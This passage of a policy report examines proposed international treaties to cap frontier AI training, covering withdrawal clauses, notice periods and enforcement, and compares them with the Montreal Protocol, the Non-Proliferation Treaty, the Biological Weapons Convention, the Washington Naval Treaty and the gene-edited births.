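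States outside the agreement would normally get no chips or chip-making equipment from members, who could also refuse to rent them computing power. Members would get to keep their chips, under supervision, which gives countries a reason to join. Outsiders would also be subject to Protective Actions. A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it, so Scher and colleagues justify these actions by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack, so many governments would dispute its use against a training run. Outsiders would also not be bound by members' promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action.

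Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and that it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Because their proposal lets members keep their chips, a country that broke the agreement could begin a forbidden training run almost at once. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries far more time to intervene. But the world would then lose most of the benefits of existing AI.

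### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft also lets a country leave lawfully with 12 months' notice. During that time, the country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or placing important data centres in other countries that could seize them.

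*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that members have no such power over each other. In its scenario, NATO countries and China have signed, some weaker countries have not, and members comply mainly to protect their reputations. The paper recommends four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how fast an outsider might catch up. If a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, the members should be free to resume before it overtakes them. The fastest planned data centre of about a gigawatt will take 12 months to build, but the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. If the outsider matched that and then trained for 29 days, it would finish after about five months. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free after four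 months under Finke's rule and after 12 under MIRI's. The longer period is workable in MIRI's draft only because members could attack the outsider's data centre instead of racing the outsider.

A four-month notice period suits a limit so high that reaching it takes a whole frontier data centre, as Finke assumes. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an outsider would need only 1,000 chips to reach it and might fit them into an existing building within weeks. Finke accepts that construction times could be shorter for a lower limit. But a shorter notice period would make it easier for a member to leave just to race. A country that has decided to race may not wait out its notice period anyway, since by Finke's assumptions it would lose little except its reputation.

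Finke proposes that the whole agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This avoids defining "safe" at the start, but developers that expected no extension could spend the last years preparing to race. The threat to end one's own restraint would also weaken as the end date approached, because less restraint would be left to lose.

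If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A country might still be able to leave legally, because the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members could count as such a change.

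## How earlier international limits fared

Governments and scientists have tried to limit dangerous technologies before, using many of the tools now proposed for AI. The results range from a treaty that phased out nearly everything it banned to a scientific consensus that a single researcher broke.

| Case | The line | Who could cross it | How a breach came to light | What the breach cost | What happened |
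|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | End production of ozone-depleting chemicals, in stages | Chemical manufacturers | Air samples from remote stations | A crackdown by the producers' own government | Members phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No nuclear weapons beyond the five countries that had them | States with advanced nuclear industries | Inspections, intelligence and test explosions | Sanctions and isolation | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
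| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Any state with good laboratories | An accident, a defector and a confession | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Caps on the size and total tonnage of large warships | Five naval powers | Foreign navies' observation and guesswork | Nothing until the treaty collapsed | It lasted about 14 years, with some cheating |
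| Gene-edited births, 2018 | No pregnancies from edited embryos | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | A journalist and the researcher's own announcement | Three years in prison and a fine | Three children were born |

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to phase out CFCs and similar chemicals. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

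Industry could switch to other chemicals. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) explains that the ozone treaty itself prompted the development of replacements. The later ones barely affect ozone, but some are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase those down too.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions. UNEP's *Article 4*, the original text on trade, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members later had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members, and to draw up a list of products containing them that they would no longer import from those countries. These rules didn't need non-members' consent because they governed only what members did.

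Two rules in the current text of the Montreal Protocol, as UNEP publishes it, would suit a limit on AI. Under the first, a non-member can avoid the trade bans if it submits its data and the members find that it fully complies, so the penalty depends on a country's conduct rather than on whether it has signed. Under the second, a member that refuses a later tightening of the limits counts as a non-member for the chemicals concerned. A limit on AI would need a similar rule if its compute threshold had to fall as training became more efficient.

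Poorer countries also gained from joining. The treaty's Multilateral Fund helps them meet their obligations (WMO's *Expanding the Watch*).

The best-documented breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported that CFC production ended by the start of 2010, so the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 its decline had slowed. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) explains that two networks sample the air at 13 remote sites. Scientists know how quickly the gas breaks down, so they can calculate emissions from these measurements. Two stations in eastern Asia also detected plumes of pollution, and scientists used wind records to trace them mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

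| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The Chinese government cracked down on CFC-11 production after scientists announced in 2018 that emissions had risen, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant*. Within a year, global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) think ozone recovery was not substantially delayed, perhaps because the rise was reported promptly and China responded.

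This is a good result, with some gaps. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because there are too few monitoring stations, and in 2022 NOAA could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. The Chinese government was also acting against manufacturers on its own territory. It might have responded very differently if the banned production had been a state project.

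Detection took about five years, but the delay mattered little because the ozone layer responds slowly. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere. In five years, an AI developer could complete about 60 training runs of 29 days each.

An exemption may do more damage to the ozone layer than the cheating did. Negotiators exempted chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the researchers' finding that about 3.6 per cent now leaks and that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if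 use had stayed at its 2000 level and leakage had matched the assumption. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI limit could fail in the same way if it exempted safety research, or training methods that seemed unimportant when governments wrote it.

The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was the largest in a decade, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this to unusual weather. Scientists still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

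### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred every other member from acquiring any. In return, the others got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. They also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Finke calls this degree of control by an international body unprecedented and attributes it to fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Today's leaders are much less united about the danger from AI.

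About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Pakistan tested in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though most experts believe it had some before the treaty existed.

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not catch every member that cheated. Iraq joined the treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, they had mostly visited sites that Iraq itself had declared.

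Inspectors caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium production, but this did little to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992, their samples showed that the country had produced plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. It refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision just before its notice period ended. (Finke says the period was six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three.) The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, but feared a war that would devastate South Korea and negotiated a freeze instead. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and tested a bomb in 2006.

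Other governments therefore had 14 years' warning. In terms of the earlier inequality, the chance of detection was high but the penalty was too small, because the only measure likely to stop the programme risked starting a war. Many countries, including the United States, still regard the withdrawal as invalid, but this has not led North Korea to give up any warheads.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

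The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It allows the same materials for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so whether a laboratory that grows anthrax is violating the convention depends on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

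The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and included work on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but couldn't prove it, and they learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

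This record should lower expectations about whistleblowers. If 30,000 people work on a secret programme and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it, exposure is 95 per cent likely within a year. The Soviet programme stayed secret much longer, because the state could imprison anyone who talked and many employees knew only their own part of the work. A secret AI project would probably need far fewer people.

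The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and none has ever withdrawn. Finke notes that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, while Russia accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. Because the convention has no inspectors, an innocent country has no good way to prove its compliance. A ban on AI research that relied on a developer's stated purpose would have the same weakness.

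### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty to stop competing to build ever larger battleships. It limited a battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. It also capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on weapons that nobody had built yet.

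The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade, and its members scrapped dozens of ships. Few countries could build a battleship, and each ship took years to complete in a shipyard that others could watch. The treaty also saved its members a lot of money.

After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies competed in whatever the treaty still permitted. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many at that limit. It also let the United States and Japan turn unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, a type of ship that would soon make battleships obsolete. A cap on pre-training could similarly push AI developers towards post-training.

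Some countries also lied. Japan and Italy declared several cruisers to be within the 10,000-ton limit when they weighed well over it. Observers could see a ship but could not weigh it, much as a satellite can now show a data centre but not the size of a training run.

Japan came to resent the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it only three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

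An AI limit that froze the American lead over China would have the same defect as these tonnage caps. China might agree to the limit while weak and withdraw once its own chip industry was ready.

### The gene-edited births

Scientists can alter an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting child would pass on to descendants. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with such an embryo before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but there was no criminal penalty for breaking them.

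In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A journalist had found the records of his clinical trial just before the announcement. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had argued against them, but none had made them public.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

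The punishment could not undo the births, but it may have discouraged imitators. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 is not known to have carried them out. This kind of deterrence works only if courts and governments can still punish those responsible after the first breach.

### Which features went with success

| Case | Few capable actors | Activity that outsiders can see | Substitutes | Gains from membership |
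|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Fairly few producers | Yes, in the air | Yes | Trade and funding |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | An ally's protection, for some | Nuclear technology and fewer nuclear neighbours |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | Few |
| Large warships | Five | Mostly | Other types of ship | Large savings |
| Gene-edited babies | No | No | Yes, for patients | None |
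| Frontier AI | For now | Data centres, but not what they compute | For some uses | Only if governments create them |

The Montreal Protocol had all four features and did best. The biological weapons and gene-editing limits lacked most of them, and each failed to stop a determined actor. But five cases are too few to show how much each feature mattered. The naval treaty collapsed even though only five countries could break it and most of their shipbuilding was visible.

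Few actors can train frontier AI for now, because it takes so many chips. The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb has changed little since 1945, so inspectors can keep tracking the same quantities of plutonium, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. An AI agreement that started with as few capable actors as the NPT could therefore lose that advantage within years instead of decades.

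Outsiders can see only part of AI development. CFCs drift around the world, so scientists could detect the Chinese emissions without entering a factory. Training a model leaves no comparable trace, so outsiders need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips computed.

Existing models and specialised systems could substitute for more powerful AI in many commercial and scientific uses, but not when the goal is to be ahead of others. In the gene-editing case, doctors already had a safe way for men with HIV to father uninfected children, so the patients did not need He Jiankui's experiment. But no existing treatment could make him the first person to edit a baby's genes. A military that wants AI more powerful than its rival's is in a similar position.

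Countries would gain little from joining an AI agreement as things stand, but governments could change that. Members could reserve advanced chips for countries that kept to the limit, including non-members that submitted to checks, as the Montreal Protocol does with the chemicals it controls. This incentive would stop working once China could make enough chips of its own.

### Whether only easy limits survive

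Sceptics can object that successful treaties mostly record what countries wanted to do anyway. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) asks why the United States readily accepted the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He attributes the difference partly to America's own interests, as presented in a domestic cost-benefit analysis, and partly to the different payoffs of the two agreements. He notes that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if they did it alone.

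The earlier model of ten countries shows how misleading such a success can be. In that model, a country that held back lost 3.5 and gave every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, so none would hold back alone. If the loss were only 0.5, every country would hold back with or without a treaty. A treaty would then have full compliance without having changed any country's behavior.

Other agreements support the sceptics. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted the missile defences that the treaty restricted. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties, but Finke reports that only 57 had submitted their emissions plans seven months after the 2025 deadline. The United States has twice given notice to leave the agreement. The naval treaty limited the most expensive weapons of its time, but it lasted only until one member decided the limits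 were no longer worth keeping.

However, governments can make a limit easier to keep. The Montreal Protocol made CFC replacements more attractive by guaranteeing a market for them, and its trade bans and fund gave countries that would not have acted alone reasons to join. These effects are hard to separate because they all pushed in the same direction. In a comment on Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks Sunstein's comparison understates the differences between ozone depletion and climate change.

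The NPT is better evidence that a limit can change what governments do, because it covers weapons that some governments had wanted enough to pursue. South Korea and Taiwan both started work on nuclear weapons and stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was not the only cause, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their security, and South Africa's political system was changing. A country that gave up frontier AI might likewise want a guarantee that it could use someone else's or be protected by it.

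The objection therefore weakens any argument that AI can be limited because CFCs were. The ozone treaty would be a fair precedent if governments came to believe that crossing the limit would probably ruin them, since they would then lose little by holding back. As long as they expect a decisive advantage from crossing it, the naval treaty is the closer precedent.

### Partial success as a standard

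A limit can also succeed without stopping every breach. In 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to keep North Korea from getting them, and three other nuclear-armed countries never joined, but the treaty probably helped keep the number far below what people feared.

The ozone treaty did even better by this standard. NOAA's 2022 assessment compares the actual outcome with an extreme scenario in which ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, which would have more than tripled them between 1987 and 2026. The illegal CFC-11 was a small setback compared with that increase.

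Counting the breaches prevented makes sense when each one adds a limited amount of harm, as each factory's emissions do. If a single AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a better measure is how long the limit delays the first breach. For example, a limit might reduce the yearly chance of a first breach from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

| | No limit | Imperfect limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first breach | 2 years | 10 years |
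| Chance of no breach in 5 years | 3% | 59% |
| Chance of no breach in 20 years | Almost 0 | 12% |

The imperfect limit will probably fail within 20 years, but on average it gains eight years, far more than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. By this standard, an AI treaty that lasted as long as the naval treaty could be a success, even though the naval treaty ended in a new arms race.

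The nuclear comparison may understate the danger of breaching a limit on AI. When the NPT failed to stop a country from getting the bomb, fear of retaliation could still deter that country from using it. Ash argues that building a superintelligence amounts to using it. If so, there may be no second defence once a country breaches the limit.
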